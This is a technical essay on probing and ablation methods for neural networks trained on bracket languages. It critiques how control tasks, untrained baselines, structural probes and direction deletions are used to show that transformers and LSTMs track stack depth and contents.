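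The control probe's accuracy depends on how the experimenter randomises the labels. If the experimenter shuffles the true depths among positions, each depth stays as common as before. The control probe then learns to predict the most common depth, and is as accurate as always guessing that depth. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, uses this kind of control and averages the results over ten shuffles. If the experimenter instead draws each label uniformly from the C possible depths, the control probe learns nothing about how common each depth is, and its accuracy is about 1/C.

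The difference matters more as the number of stacks grows. In the recipe that Bhattamishra and colleagues used for Shuffle-k, the program generates an ordinary Dyck-k string and changes only the target predictions. Assume that each open bracket is equally likely to be of any type, independently of the others. When D brackets are open in total, a given stack is empty with probability

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^{D}$$

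With three open brackets, the chance that a given stack is empty is 12.5% for Shuffle-2 and 58% for Shuffle-6. The last column of the table is calculated as if the total depth were equally likely to be any number from 0 to 6. Real strings won't follow that distribution exactly, but the trend doesn't depend on it. With more stacks, each one is empty more often, so always answering "zero" is correct more often.

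In this illustration, a control that kept the class frequencies would therefore have scored around 62% on Shuffle-6, limiting selectivity to about 38%. The reported selectivity is 85.8%, so the control scored at most 14.2%. Even if every string consisted of 25 opening brackets followed by 25 closing ones, always guessing the most common depth would still be right more than a fifth of the time. The randomised labels probably did not keep the class frequencies, although a badly trained control probe could produce the same result.

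Selectivity then becomes raw accuracy minus a small number, so a probe can score well by guessing the most common depth. In the illustration, a probe that ignored the hidden state and always answered "zero" on Shuffle-6 would be right 62% of the time. If the control scored one in seven (14%), that probe's selectivity would be 48%, about the same as the real probe's on Dyck-1.

The real probe on Shuffle-6 did much better than that, since its accuracy must have been at least 85.8%, so the hidden state must contain information about depth. But the rise from 48.8% to 85.8% doesn't necessarily mean that networks with more counters store each one more clearly. Empty stacks are easier to guess and probably easier to read. If the network holds depth divided by length, an empty stack gives a ratio of exactly zero at every length, while depths of 4 and 5 give ratios that overlap as the length changes.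 Dyck-1 has more of the large depths, so it is harder for the linear probe. Reporting the raw accuracies alongside the accuracy of the best constant guess would show how much of the rise is left to explain.

Hewitt and Liang's control task would not transfer directly to brackets, because Dyck-1 has only two symbols. If each symbol were given a fixed random depth, any probe would score close to 100% on this control, and selectivity could only be near zero or negative. The nearest equivalent to a distinct word is a distinct prefix of a string. An experimenter could assign each prefix a random depth, drawn with the real frequencies, and measure how many of these depths a probe can memorise.

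Even a well-built control can mislead, because it assumes that the hidden state contains nothing that helps predict the random labels, so any success on them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case where this assumption seems to fail. A probe that worked by prompting a language model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones, which made it appear the least selective probe in the comparison. Other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. Low selectivity may partly reflect the network, since a hidden state that clearly identifies each word makes any function of the word easier to learn, including a random one.

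### Comparing with an untrained network

Besides running a control task, which changes only the labels, researchers can keep the true labels and train the probe on an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are still random. If the probe predicts depth just as well from the copy, its accuracy on the trained network is not evidence that the network learned to represent depth during training.

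For transformers, this is a serious possibility. The attention scores of an untrained transformer are typically close to zero, so each head gives almost equal weight to every symbol so far. Let u and v be the random vectors that opening and closing brackets contribute. After t symbols, the average is

$$\frac{n_{\text{open}}\,u + n_{\text{close}}\,v}{t} = \frac{u+v}{2} + \frac{\text{depth}}{t}\cdot\frac{u-v}{2}$$

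Depth divided by length is therefore present along the direction u − v before any training. The same argument works for each bracket type in Shuffle-6, provided the hidden state has enough dimensions to keep the twelve symbols apart. The 64 dimensions in Singh's network are more than enough. Any positional signals add a term that depends only on length.

Random transformers can even use such quantities. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only the embedding layers, which translate between symbols and vectors, and left everything else at its random starting values. These networks could balance parentheses and do other tasks, such as modular arithmetic and decimal addition. The result doesn't rule out trained counters, but it does mean that a probe's success has to be compared with what the architecture provides without training. The selectivities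 in Singh's table come without that comparison.

In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe predicted parts of speech almost as accurately from an untrained recurrent network (96.3%) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6%). Selectivity separated the two better, at 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. Giving the probe fewer training examples can also help separate trained networks from untrained ones. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work in which the trained networks did clearly better once the probe had less data to memorise from.

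### Depth or position?

A probe may also be reading position. In a Dyck-1 string, depth has the same parity as the number of symbols read and can't exceed that number. Position alone therefore rules out at least half of the possible depths near the middle of a long string, and it determines the depth exactly at the first symbol. Many transformers receive an explicit position signal, so this information is easy to find in their hidden states.

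*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) deals with a similar problem in large language models. It uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, drawn at the real success rate, to test whether the probe can tell positions apart. A second control shuffles the true labels among states at the same position, so anything the real probe achieves beyond it must come from differences between states that share a position. All 50 main probes did better than this second control.

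The second control would suit depth probes well. Shuffling the depth labels only among hidden states at the same position, such as symbol 12, preserves how common each depth is at each position, including the odd–even pattern. It would also correct the class-frequency problem in the Shuffle-k figures. A simpler version compares a few chosen strings of equal length. A good probe gives `(((())))((` and `()()()()((` the same depth, 2, although they look different, and gives `((((((((((` a depth of 10.

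### Longer and deeper strings

Testing on longer strings separates depth from position more clearly, and testing on deeper ones shows whether the probe can read depth in general or only recognize the depths it was trained on. But the network itself may fail on such strings. On Shuffle-2, Bhattamishra and colleagues' transformers with absolute positional encodings got every string right up to 50 symbols, 85.2% of those between 51 and 100, and 63.3% of those between 101 and 150. If a depth probe gets worse over the same range, the network may have stopped tracking depth, or it may still encode depth in a form the probe no longer fits. Reporting the network's accuracy on the same strings, or probing only the strings it gets right, makes the result easier to interpret.

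The choice of score matters here too. For a regression probe, the usual alternatives are the correlation r and

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (d - \hat d)^2}{\sum (d - \bar d)^2}$$

where $\hat d$ is the predicted depth and $\bar d$ is the mean depth of the test set. Always guessing that mean gives an R² of zero, and anything worse gives a negative value. Suppose the true depths are 4, 6, 8 and 10 and the probe predicts 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but R² is −1.7. The probe has the order right and every count wrong.

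On strings nested more deeply than usual, the ridge probe of Sharma and colleagues had a correlation of 0.38 with depth and an R² of −1.00. They prefer correlation because average depth differs so much between the ordinary and the deeper strings. A correlation of 0.38 is weak evidence for a count, although a change of scale needn't mean that the network has lost the information. Publishing both scores lets readers see whether the probe's predictions fail to track depth or are only off in scale.

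*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* offers a related score for regression probes, the fraction by which the real probe's error is lower than the control probe's. With shuffled labels and squared error, the control probe predicts roughly the mean label, so on ordinary test strings the score is close to R².

If a depth probe beats the best constant guess, an untrained network and a position-matched control, and still works on longer and deeper strings, that would be strong evidence that training has made depth decodable. The network might still not use that information. Singh tested whether it does by deleting a probed direction, but Tiwari and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether the representations they found play a causal role.

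## Can the stack's contents be read as well as its depth?

A depth probe recovers only the height of the stack. In Dyck-2, a stack of height 3 can hold any of eight sequences of round and square brackets, from `(((` to `[[[`, and even separate counts of the two types don't determine their order. To show that a network stores a stack, a probe has to predict the type of bracket at each position.

### The top of the stack

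A stack-top probe is a linear classifier with one class for each bracket type and one for an empty stack. Sharma and colleagues trained one on the final hidden states of a Dyck-(20,10) transformer, and it made no errors. It still made none when trained on short strings and tested on long ones, or trained on shallow strings and tested on deep ones. Depth was much harder to read from the same hidden states. Even on ordinary strings, the depth probe's predictions had a correlation of only 0.67 with the true depth.

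Sharma and colleagues also changed the type of one opening bracket and looked at the position where the network has to close it. The stack-top probe's prediction always matched the altered string, while the depth probe was equally accurate on both strings. This is a good check that the stack-top probe responds to bracket type.

The perfect score is unsurprising because the network's output layer is also linear. It scores each symbol with a weighted sum of the final hidden state's values. When the network predicts correctly, the highest-scoring closing bracket has the same type as the stack top. The output layer is therefore already a stack-top probe, and any network that closes its brackets correctly will pass this test at its last layer. Probing earlier layers is more informative because it can show at which layer the type becomes available.

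Half the positions in a balanced string are also too easy, because they come right after an opening bracket, when the stack top is the symbol the network has just read. It is better to score the probe only after closing brackets, when the top is an older bracket.

A transformer's attention pattern can show where the stack top is without a trained probe. Sharma and colleagues found that at closing brackets, the second layer put at least 98% of its attention on the stack top, compared with about 1.3% if attention were spread evenly. This shows which bracket the network attends to, but not whether any single hidden state contains the rest of the stack.

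### Below the top

To read the rest, an experimenter can train a separate classifier for each place in the stack:

$$f_i(h) = W_i h + b_i$$

Here i = 1 is the top, i = 2 is the bracket beneath it, and so on. Each classifier chooses among the k bracket types and "no bracket". After the prefix `([[`, the correct answers are square, square, round, and then "no bracket" for every deeper place.

A probe can predict a stack's contents fairly accurately without any information about their order. In a Dyck-2 stack of height 3 with random bracket types, a probe that has only the count of each type and always predicts the more common one will be right for 75% of the brackets on average. Stacks with the same counts in a different order, such as `([` and `[(`, make a fairer test, because counts alone give no better than 50% accuracy on them.

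Sennhauser and Berwick looked for stack contents in the same 2018 study in which their depth probe did poorly. They froze an LSTM with 20 hidden units, trained only to choose between two types of closing bracket, and trained a second LSTM to reconstruct the previous symbols from the first one's hidden state. They then divided those symbols into brackets that were still open, which could affect a later prediction, and those from closed pairs, which could not. After `{[{}][`, for example, only the first and last symbols still matter.

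For the fourth-to-last symbol, the second LSTM got the bracket type wrong less than 1.8% of the time if the bracket was still open, and 33% of the time if it no longer mattered. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Irrelevant brackets around ten symbols back were unrecoverable.

This is better evidence for a stack than the depth results. If a bracket is still open after three more symbols, one or three other brackets must be open above it, so it is never at the top of the stack. The network had therefore kept information that it did not need for its next prediction. It is also unlikely that the network was simply storing recent symbols, because the open and closed brackets being compared were equally far back.

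Sennhauser and Berwick nevertheless concluded that the LSTM had not learned the rules of the language, because it generalised poorly. When they left out certain nesting depths during training, a ten-unit LSTM made on average 5.9 times as many errors on those depths as on the ones it had seen. The number of hidden units needed also appeared to grow exponentially with nesting depth, although a stack's memory grows only linearly. These results are good reasons to doubt that the network had a general procedure for pushing and popping. But it could still have held the correct stack on familiar strings, and the reconstruction results suggest it often did.

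### The same stack in two formats

Whether a linear probe finds a stack depends on how the network stores it. Hewitt and colleagues construct a recurrent network with m slots, each containing one unit per bracket type. An opening bracket goes into the first slot and pushes the others back by one, and a closing bracket moves them forward again. If each slot lists its round unit first and its square unit second, a network with three slots stores `([` as 01, 10, 00. The network has two sets of slots, one for use after opening brackets and one for use after closing brackets, and the set not in use contains only zeros. A linear probe can therefore read the i-th element by adding the i-th slots of the two sets.

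A network can also pack the entire stack into one number. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe a scheme, dating back to Siegelmann and Sontag in 1992, that treats the brackets as base-4 digits after the point. A round bracket is the digit 1 and a square bracket is the digit 3, with the top of the stack first. Pushing a bracket with digit a changes the stored number v to (v + a)/4, and popping a bracket with digit a changes v to 4v − a.

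| Open brackets, oldest first | Stored number | Top | Second element |
|---|---|---|---|
| `((` | 0.3125 | round | round |
| `[(` | 0.4375 | round | square |
| `([` | 0.8125 | square | round |
| `[[` | 0.9375 | square | square |

A linear probe can read the top bracket from this number, because that bracket is square whenever the number is above 0.5. The second bracket alternates between round and square down the table, so no single threshold can separate the two, and a linear probe gets it right for at most three of the four stacks. The probe would miss information that the network could recover just by popping the top bracket. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, a blog post about a probe for English sentence structure, points out that a probe can test only whether information is present in a form the probe can extract.

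The packed format also explains how a network could track a stack on familiar strings but fail on deeper ones. Switching a bracket between round and square changes the stored number by 0.5 if the bracket is at the top of the stack, but by only about 0.000002 if it is tenth, so a small error in the number erases the oldest brackets first.

### Training a stack into the network

The 2020 experiments of Bhattamishra and colleagues included one that looks similar to Sennhauser and Berwick's but answers a different question. When they probed for depth, they used LSTMs that had already finished training on Dyck-2, and recovered it perfectly. To read the stack's contents, they attached ten linear layers to the LSTM's output, one for each place in the stack, and trained these layers and the LSTM together. The combined loss was

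$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \frac{1}{20}\,L_{\text{stack}}$$

where $L_{\text{next}}$ measures errors in predicting the valid next symbols, and $L_{\text{stack}}$ is the average cross-entropy loss of the ten layers.

The network was trained on strings of 2 to 50 symbols, nested at most ten deep. It learned to predict the stack elements on new strings of this kind, and could still do so on strings of 52 to 150 symbols.

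Bhattamishra and colleagues scored each element in two ways. Accuracy is the share of strings in which the i-th layer is right at every step. Few short strings nest deeply, so the layer for the tenth element could get high accuracy by always predicting "no bracket". They therefore also measured recall, which counts only strings that reach depth i. Their published chart averages each score over all ten elements, so it doesn't show how recall changes with depth in the stack. An average recall of 95% could mean 95% for every element, or 100% for nine and 50% for the tenth. Separate scores would be useful because the oldest brackets are the hardest to keep in the packed format.

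The more important limitation is that the stack loss changed the LSTM itself, adjusting the hidden state at every training step to make the stack elements easier for linear layers to read. The experiment therefore shows that an LSTM can hold a linearly readable stack of up to ten brackets while also predicting the next symbol, but not that an LSTM trained only to predict would develop one.

This problem remains even though the stack loss has a weight of only 1/20. Once the network predicts the next symbol almost perfectly, the prediction loss is close to zero, and the stack loss may be most of what is left to reduce. Guessing evenly among three options gives a cross-entropy loss of about 1.1, which adds about 0.055 to the total after weighting.

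A direct test would be to train the LSTM on next-symbol prediction alone, freeze it, and then fit the same ten layers. If recall stayed high for every element, the prediction task would have been enough to produce the stack. If recall fell, either the auxiliary loss helped produce the stack in the original experiment, or the frozen network may store its stack in a format that linear layers can't read. *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a hand-designed network of 23 units with a working stack for Dyck-2, which would help to check the probes because its stack is known.

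Some researchers build the stack into the architecture. In *StackTrans* (2025), a transformer has a separate stack of hidden states and learns to control its push and pop operations. Finding a stack in such a model is unsurprising, but it would still be worth checking whether the stored elements correspond to open brackets.

### A probe for the whole tree

Nested brackets also form a tree, in which each pair sits inside another. *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) presents a way to look for trees in the hidden states of language models. These trees link the words of an English sentence according to grammar. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, and a word's depth is the number of links from the root.

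The structural probe is a matrix B that transforms the hidden states so that squared distances between them match distances in the tree:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{tree distance}(i,j)$$

Training adjusts B to reduce the average absolute error over all pairs of words in each sentence. As *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out, the method really consists of two probes. The other learns its own matrix B to make the squared length of each transformed vector match depth:

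$$\lVert B h_i \rVert^2 \approx \text{depth}(i)$$

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but did not establish why. Geometry may be part of the reason. If a word has three dependents, each is one link from the word and two links from the other dependents. With ordinary distances, any two dependents would have to be on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three. With squared distances, they can lie at right angles to one another. More generally, if every link in a tree has length 1 and its own perpendicular direction, the squared distance between two points equals the number of links between them, by Pythagoras' theorem.

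To apply this to brackets, we must choose a tree. One convention makes each matched pair a node and attaches it to the pair around it, or to a root if it is outermost. Each bracket symbol is a leaf attached to its pair, so the two brackets of a pair are at distance 2, as in the work of Sharma and colleagues. In `([]())`, let b and c be the directions of the links from the outer pair to the square pair and the inner round pair. Let $e_1$ to $e_6$ be the directions of the links to the six symbols.

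| Symbols compared | Steps apart in the string | Tree distance | Difference between ideal vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st `(` and 6th `)` | 5 | 2 | $e_1 - e_6$ |
| 1st `(` and 2nd `[` | 1 | 3 | $e_1 - b - e_2$ |
| 3rd `]` and 4th `(` | 1 | 4 | $b + e_3 - c - e_4$ |

The squared length of each difference is the number of terms in it, which equals the tree distance. The symbols furthest apart in the string are closest in the tree, so a probe that had learned only position would do badly here. Tree depth is 2 for the outer brackets and 3 for the inner ones. It differs slightly from the depth a counter tracks, because a closing bracket has the same tree depth as its partner, while the counter has already gone down by one.

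The rank of B is the number of independent directions in the hidden state that the probe can use. Hewitt and Manning tested models whose hidden states had 768 or 1,024 dimensions, and found no improvement beyond a rank of 64 or 128. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) still uses a rank of 64. A low rank means a small part of the hidden state is enough to recover the tree, but an exact match for n symbols requires at least n − 1 directions, or 49 for a 50-symbol string.

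The probe did well on English. Hewitt and Manning built a tree by linking words that the probe predicted to be close together, then checked what percentage of the links were correct. The best layer of BERT, a transformer language model, scored 82.5%, and ELMo scored 77.0%. A randomly initialised recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors scored 59.8%, and linking each word to the next scored 48.9%.

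However, a good score on this probe does not show that the network stores a stack. In `(()())`, the stack is `((` after both the second and the fourth symbol. A network that stored only the stack would have identical hidden states at these two positions, so the probe would give a distance of zero whatever its matrix. But the two brackets belong to different pairs and are at tree distance 4. A perfect stack would therefore fail the distance probe, which requires the hidden states to record which pair each symbol belonged to, even after that pair has closed.

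The distances also leave out bracket type, which a stack must contain. For example, `([])` and `[()]` have different brackets but the same tree. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes a similar gap for English, where the structural probe's distances do not capture the type or direction of the links between words. The probe's depth version matches a stack better, because every open bracket in the slot network of Hewitt and colleagues sets exactly one unit to 1, so the squared length of the hidden state equals the stack's depth without any transformation.

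The distance probe has so far done poorly on bracket transformers. Sharma and colleagues reported that a rank-32 probe had a correlation of 0.35 with tree distance on ordinary strings, but an R² of −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the mean. They describe distance as decodable, and they found that removing small subspaces identified by the probe hardly affected the network's accuracy. But with an R² below zero, it isn't clear that the probe had found the tree. They also fitted ordinary distances rather than squared ones, as the original probe did, so a probe closer to the original might do better.

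### Stack or transcript?

A transformer may not need to discard brackets that have closed, because it can attend to every earlier position. Its hidden states may therefore contain a lot of information about the whole prefix. A sufficiently powerful probe could then compute the stack from this information, even if the network never does.

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on several kinds of artificial sequence. One kind consisted of balanced strings of 20 brackets of a single type, scattered in order among random background symbols. On simpler sequences, such as rolls of a biased die, the hidden state came to depend almost entirely on the latest symbol and the rule behind the sequence. This did not happen with the scattered brackets. Yan and colleagues attribute the difference to the bracket history,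 because no window of recent symbols can summarise it. The result is consistent with the hidden state storing a transcript of the brackets, but also with it storing a counter or a stack, since those change with every bracket too.

This makes Sennhauser and Berwick's comparison especially useful for transformers. If a probe recovers closed brackets as easily as open ones at the same distance back, the network is probably storing a record of its input. If the probe recovers only the open ones, the network has separated the stack from the rest of the history.

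With all these probes, the experimenter chooses in advance what to test for. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, instead used sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to rebuild each hidden state from a small number of active features. In a two-layer transformer trained on Dyck-2, some features became active above a certain depth. In one case, this threshold was 11 and the mean depth was 8.3. For other features, the value at an opening bracket determined the value at the matching closing bracket. These pair features appeared mostly at shallow depths.

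The autoencoders received no labels for depth or pairs, so these features are less likely to be products of the experimenter's labels. But the autoencoders captured the hidden states only partially. The original network produced valid strings more than 99% of the time, but when Menon and colleagues replaced its hidden states with the autoencoders' reconstructions, even the best type of setup averaged about 50%. They also fixed the values of comparable features in transformers trained on arithmetic expressions and simple English, and saw no effect on the output.

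## What does deleting a neuron or a probed direction show?

If a network needs the stack depth it stores, deleting that depth should make its predictions worse. But an experimenter can only remove a number from a hidden state by replacing it with another, and the replacement can also cause errors. A drop in accuracy therefore has at least two possible causes, the lost depth and the replacement value, and much of the work in an ablation experiment goes into distinguishing them.

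### Choosing a replacement value

Researchers usually replace a unit's value with zero, its average over many strings (mean ablation), or its value at some position in another string (resample ablation). Suppose a network stores the exact depth in one unit, and its prediction layer allows a closing bracket whenever that unit is above 0.5. We replace only the copy that the prediction layer receives, so the network keeps counting as before. On `(())()()`, where depth is above zero at five positions and zero at three, the results are as follows.

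| Replacement | Effect on predictions | Positions right | Chance that the whole string is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Never allows a closing bracket | 3 of 8 | 0% |
| Mean (0.75) | Always allows a closing bracket | 5 of 8 | 0% |
| Depth at a random position in a similar string | Allows one five times in eight | 4.25 of 8 on average | 0.5% |

All three replacements destroy the same information, yet they do different amounts of damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain this by separating deletion, the loss of information about the input, from spoofing, the insertion of false information. They propose optimal ablation, which replaces a component with the constant that does the least damage. In the bracket example, any constant above 0.5 is optimal and causes three errors. Zero causes five, and the two extra errors come from the false signal that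 the string is closed. In their tests on GPT-2 small, a small language model, using a task about names, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, and 33.0% as much as mean ablation.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is also an arbitrary point on a unit's scale. The best counter that Shibata and colleagues found finished every sentence at about −2, so setting it to zero would leave it two brackets away from "closed". In an LSTM, zeroing the running count itself can be worse. If we reset an ideal counter to zero after `((`, the next closing bracket takes it to −1, which no balanced string produces. We learn little about how the network normally works from its response to that value.

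Mean and resample ablation usually keep a network closer to its normal states than zeroing does, and they preserve any information that is the same across strings. This can help with brackets, because a replacement taken from the same position in another string has the correct depth parity, so any damage comes from losing the information about depth that position doesn't provide. But no replacement always does the least damage. In image classifiers, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that zeroing did significantly less damage than using the mean.

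The size of an intervention on a count also varies by position, since zeroing the count changes it by five brackets at depth 5 and by none at depth 0. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue more generally in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that zero, mean and resample ablation are all uncalibrated doses on a single scale, and that varying the dose and plotting the response is more informative.

### Deleting units one at a time

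The best-known single-unit experiment tested grammar rather than brackets. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles. They set each of the 1,300 units to zero in turn and tested whether the network still gave a higher probability to the verb form that agreed with the subject. In "the boys near the car greet", the network has to store the fact that "boys" is plural while it processes the singular noun "car", much as it would have to store an open square bracket while a round pair opens and closes.

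Two units stood out. In the table, "little change" means a drop of less than ten points.

| Sentence | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | little change |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | little change |
| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | little change | 54.2% |
| the boys greet | 100% | little change | little change |

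Deleting unit 776 harmed agreement only with plural subjects, and deleting unit 988 harmed it only with singular ones. This selectivity makes the result convincing, because a general disruption of the network would have harmed agreement with both. Each deletion therefore serves as a control for the other.

No single deletion affected the easy sentences, because the network also stored the number of the most recent noun in at least ten other units. When Lakretz and colleagues deleted those ten together, accuracy on easy sentences fell significantly more than it did for 1,000 random sets of ten units.

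They also trained a regression to predict how many phrases were open at each word, a measure close to stack depth. On words chosen so that depth was not correlated with position, it reached an R² of 0.85. Deleting the units with the largest weights in this regression impaired subject-verb agreement when another noun came in between. Unit 1150, one of these, had unusually strong connections to the gates of units 776 and 988, with the right sign to keep a stored grammatical number in place until the verb. These connections suggest how the unit contributes to agreement, which the deletion alone could not show.

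Later work has repeated the basic finding but made it harder to interpret. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2025), in *Sparse Encoding of Grammatical Gender in LSTM Language Models*, found between one and five critical units in each of eight French LSTMs. Deleting them disrupted feminine agreement much more than masculine, probably because the networks default to masculine. A bracket network could similarly default to an empty stack. Deleting the units that track one bracket type would then cause no errors where no bracket of that type was open. Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, measured how long each unit in the 2019 network's second layer retained earlier context. Units 776 and 988 had timescales of only about three words, so a unit can be critical for long-distance agreement without generally retaining context for especially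 long.

Few, if any, published experiments seem to delete a counter cell from a recurrent network trained on brackets. The nearest is probably *Can RNNs learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?* (Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues, 2021), which trained an LSTM on an artificial grammar of nested nouns and verbs. Singular and plural nouns act like two types of opening bracket, and a verb of the same number closes each one, starting with the innermost. In sentences with two or three nested pairs, deleting unit 23 lowered accuracy on outer verbs with singular subjects to near or below chance. No single-unit deletion had this effect on the innermost verb. Unit 23 encoded the grammatical number of several nouns at once, a little like a stack packed into one numerical value.

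The LSTM that Suzgun and colleagues trained on Shuffle-6 would be well suited to a direct test because it has six visible counters, one for each bracket type. If the network uses those counts, deleting the round-bracket counter should worsen its predictions for round closing brackets without affecting those for the other five types.

### Deleting a direction

When a count is spread over many units, the experimenter can delete a direction instead. Let w be a vector of length 1 that points along the direction in which a probe finds depth. The amount of w in a hidden state h is the dot product w·h, and the new state is

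$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

where α runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). As an example, take a state with two units and let w = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the network stores depth as that many copies of w, added to (−0.8, 0.6), which encodes something unrelated and lies at right angles to w.

| Depth | h | w·h | h′ with α = 0.5 | h′ with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0 | (−0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
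| 1 | (−0.2, 1.4) | 1 | (−0.5, 1.0) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.4, 2.2) | 2 | (−0.2, 1.4) | (−0.8, 0.6) |

Removing the whole component along w gives every depth the same state but leaves the unrelated information intact. Removing half of it turns a depth of 2 into a depth of 1. Deleting the first unit is the case w = (1, 0), and here it would damage both the depth information and the unrelated information.

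This sets w·h to zero, just as zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, so it has the same problem with its replacement value. In the example, removal turns every depth into 0. If w·h had been the depth minus 3, removal would have turned every depth into 3. To replace w·h with its mean m instead, we subtract (w·h − m)w from h.

### Amnesic probing

Deleting one direction may leave information about depth in other directions. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection to deal with this. The experimenter trains a linear probe, removes every direction the probe uses, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until a probe does no better than guessing the most common class.

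Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used this procedure to test whether BERT uses a grammatical property. They removed the property from BERT's final hidden states and measured how well it could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated some of the experiments and compared other ways of removing the property. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was about 94% before any removal.

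| Property removed | Experiment | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse part of speech | Elazar and colleagues | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Start of a phrase | Elazar and colleagues | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Grammatical relation | Elazar and colleagues | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| Grammatical relation | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, same method | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
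| Grammatical relation | Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |

A probe could find where phrases start with 85% accuracy, yet removing that information did not hurt performance, so it was decodable but apparently unused at that point in the network. The results for grammatical relations are harder to trust because removing over 700 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states destroys nearly all the information in them. Mean projection is more precise because it removes only one direction per class, which runs from the average state of all the other classes to the average state of that class.

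This danger is greater in a small bracket network. Strings of up to 50 symbols can have any depth from 0 to 25, so a classifier may use up to 26 directions per round, and three rounds of deletion could remove every dimension of a 64-dimensional state. A ridge regressor would be a better probe because it uses only one direction per round.

In another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct value of the deleted property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the property probably accounts for the damage. This control works poorly for counter languages. In Shuffle-k, the depths determine every correct prediction, so supplying all of them would restore perfect accuracy even if the deletion had erased the whole state. A fairer version would restore only the deleted depth and check whether the network still gets the other bracket types right.

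### Deleting depth from a transformer's final state

Singh built on the probes of Tiwari and colleagues by removing directions from transformers trained on Shuffle-k. Each transformer had one layer, like theirs, and reached perfect accuracy on held-out strings by the 25th pass through the data.

Singh trained one linear depth probe per bracket type on the final hidden states. The probe's weights form a matrix W with one row per depth and one column for each of the 64 numbers in the hidden state. Singular value decomposition of W gives the unit vector w that makes Ww longest, which is the direction in the hidden state that changes the probe's scores the most. For an ideal counter, every row of W can be a multiple of the counter's direction, in which case w is that direction. If the network uses a different direction for each depth, w captures only part of the information. Adding the same vector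 to every row of W can also change w without changing the probe's predictions, so it would be safer to subtract the average row before the decomposition.

Singh removed w from the final hidden state at every position, with α set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and passed the result through the output layer. On Shuffle-6, per-position accuracy dipped and whole-string accuracy fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh concluded that the stack representation is causally necessary for the network's performance and that no other encoding could partly make up for its loss.

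The experiment shows that the output layer depends on a direction from which a probe can read depth. A probe alone can't show this dependence, but the dependence is far from enough to show that the network implements a stack.

### Other explanations for the collapse

Singh intervened after all the attention and other computation in the transformer and re-ran only the output layer, so the intervention can't show how the network computes the count or updates it from one symbol to the next. Singh notes this limit and suggests intervening in the middle of the network next.

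At that last stage, a collapse is almost guaranteed. The output layer gives each closing bracket a score, u·h + b, and allows the bracket if the score is above zero. A closing bracket is valid whenever its depth is above zero, so in a network with perfect accuracy, the vector u must separate empty stacks from non-empty ones. A depth probe must also separate them, and in Shuffle-6 this is the most important distinction for it to make, because most stacks are empty most of the time. The probe's main direction therefore probably lies close to u. Deleting a direction that the output layer relies on heavily will damage the network's predictions, whatever that direction encodes.

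A neuron or direction whose deletion ruins a network's predictions need not encode a count. A transformer whose final state contained only six flags, each showing whether any bracket of one type is open, would make perfect predictions, and deleting a flag would ruin them just as thoroughly. A depth probe on this network would also score well. In the earlier illustration of Shuffle-6, with the total depth equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, a given stack has depth 0 at 62% of positions and depth 1 at 28%. A probe with access only to that stack's flag could predict 0 when the flag is off and 1 when it is on, and would be right 90% of the time. The selectivity of 85.8% that Singh reports for Shuffle-6 is therefore compatible with a flag.

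The random directions are a weak control for the same reason. Removing w changes a bracket's score by

$$-\alpha\,(w \cdot h)(u \cdot w)$$

so the change is large only if the hidden state contains a lot of w and the output layer also reads w strongly. In 64 dimensions, a random direction typically has an overlap of about one-eighth with any given vector. Both factors are then about one-eighth of their maximum, and the change in score is about one sixty-fourth of the largest possible. Most scores will not cross zero after such a small change, so the random deletions show only that the network tolerates small disturbances.

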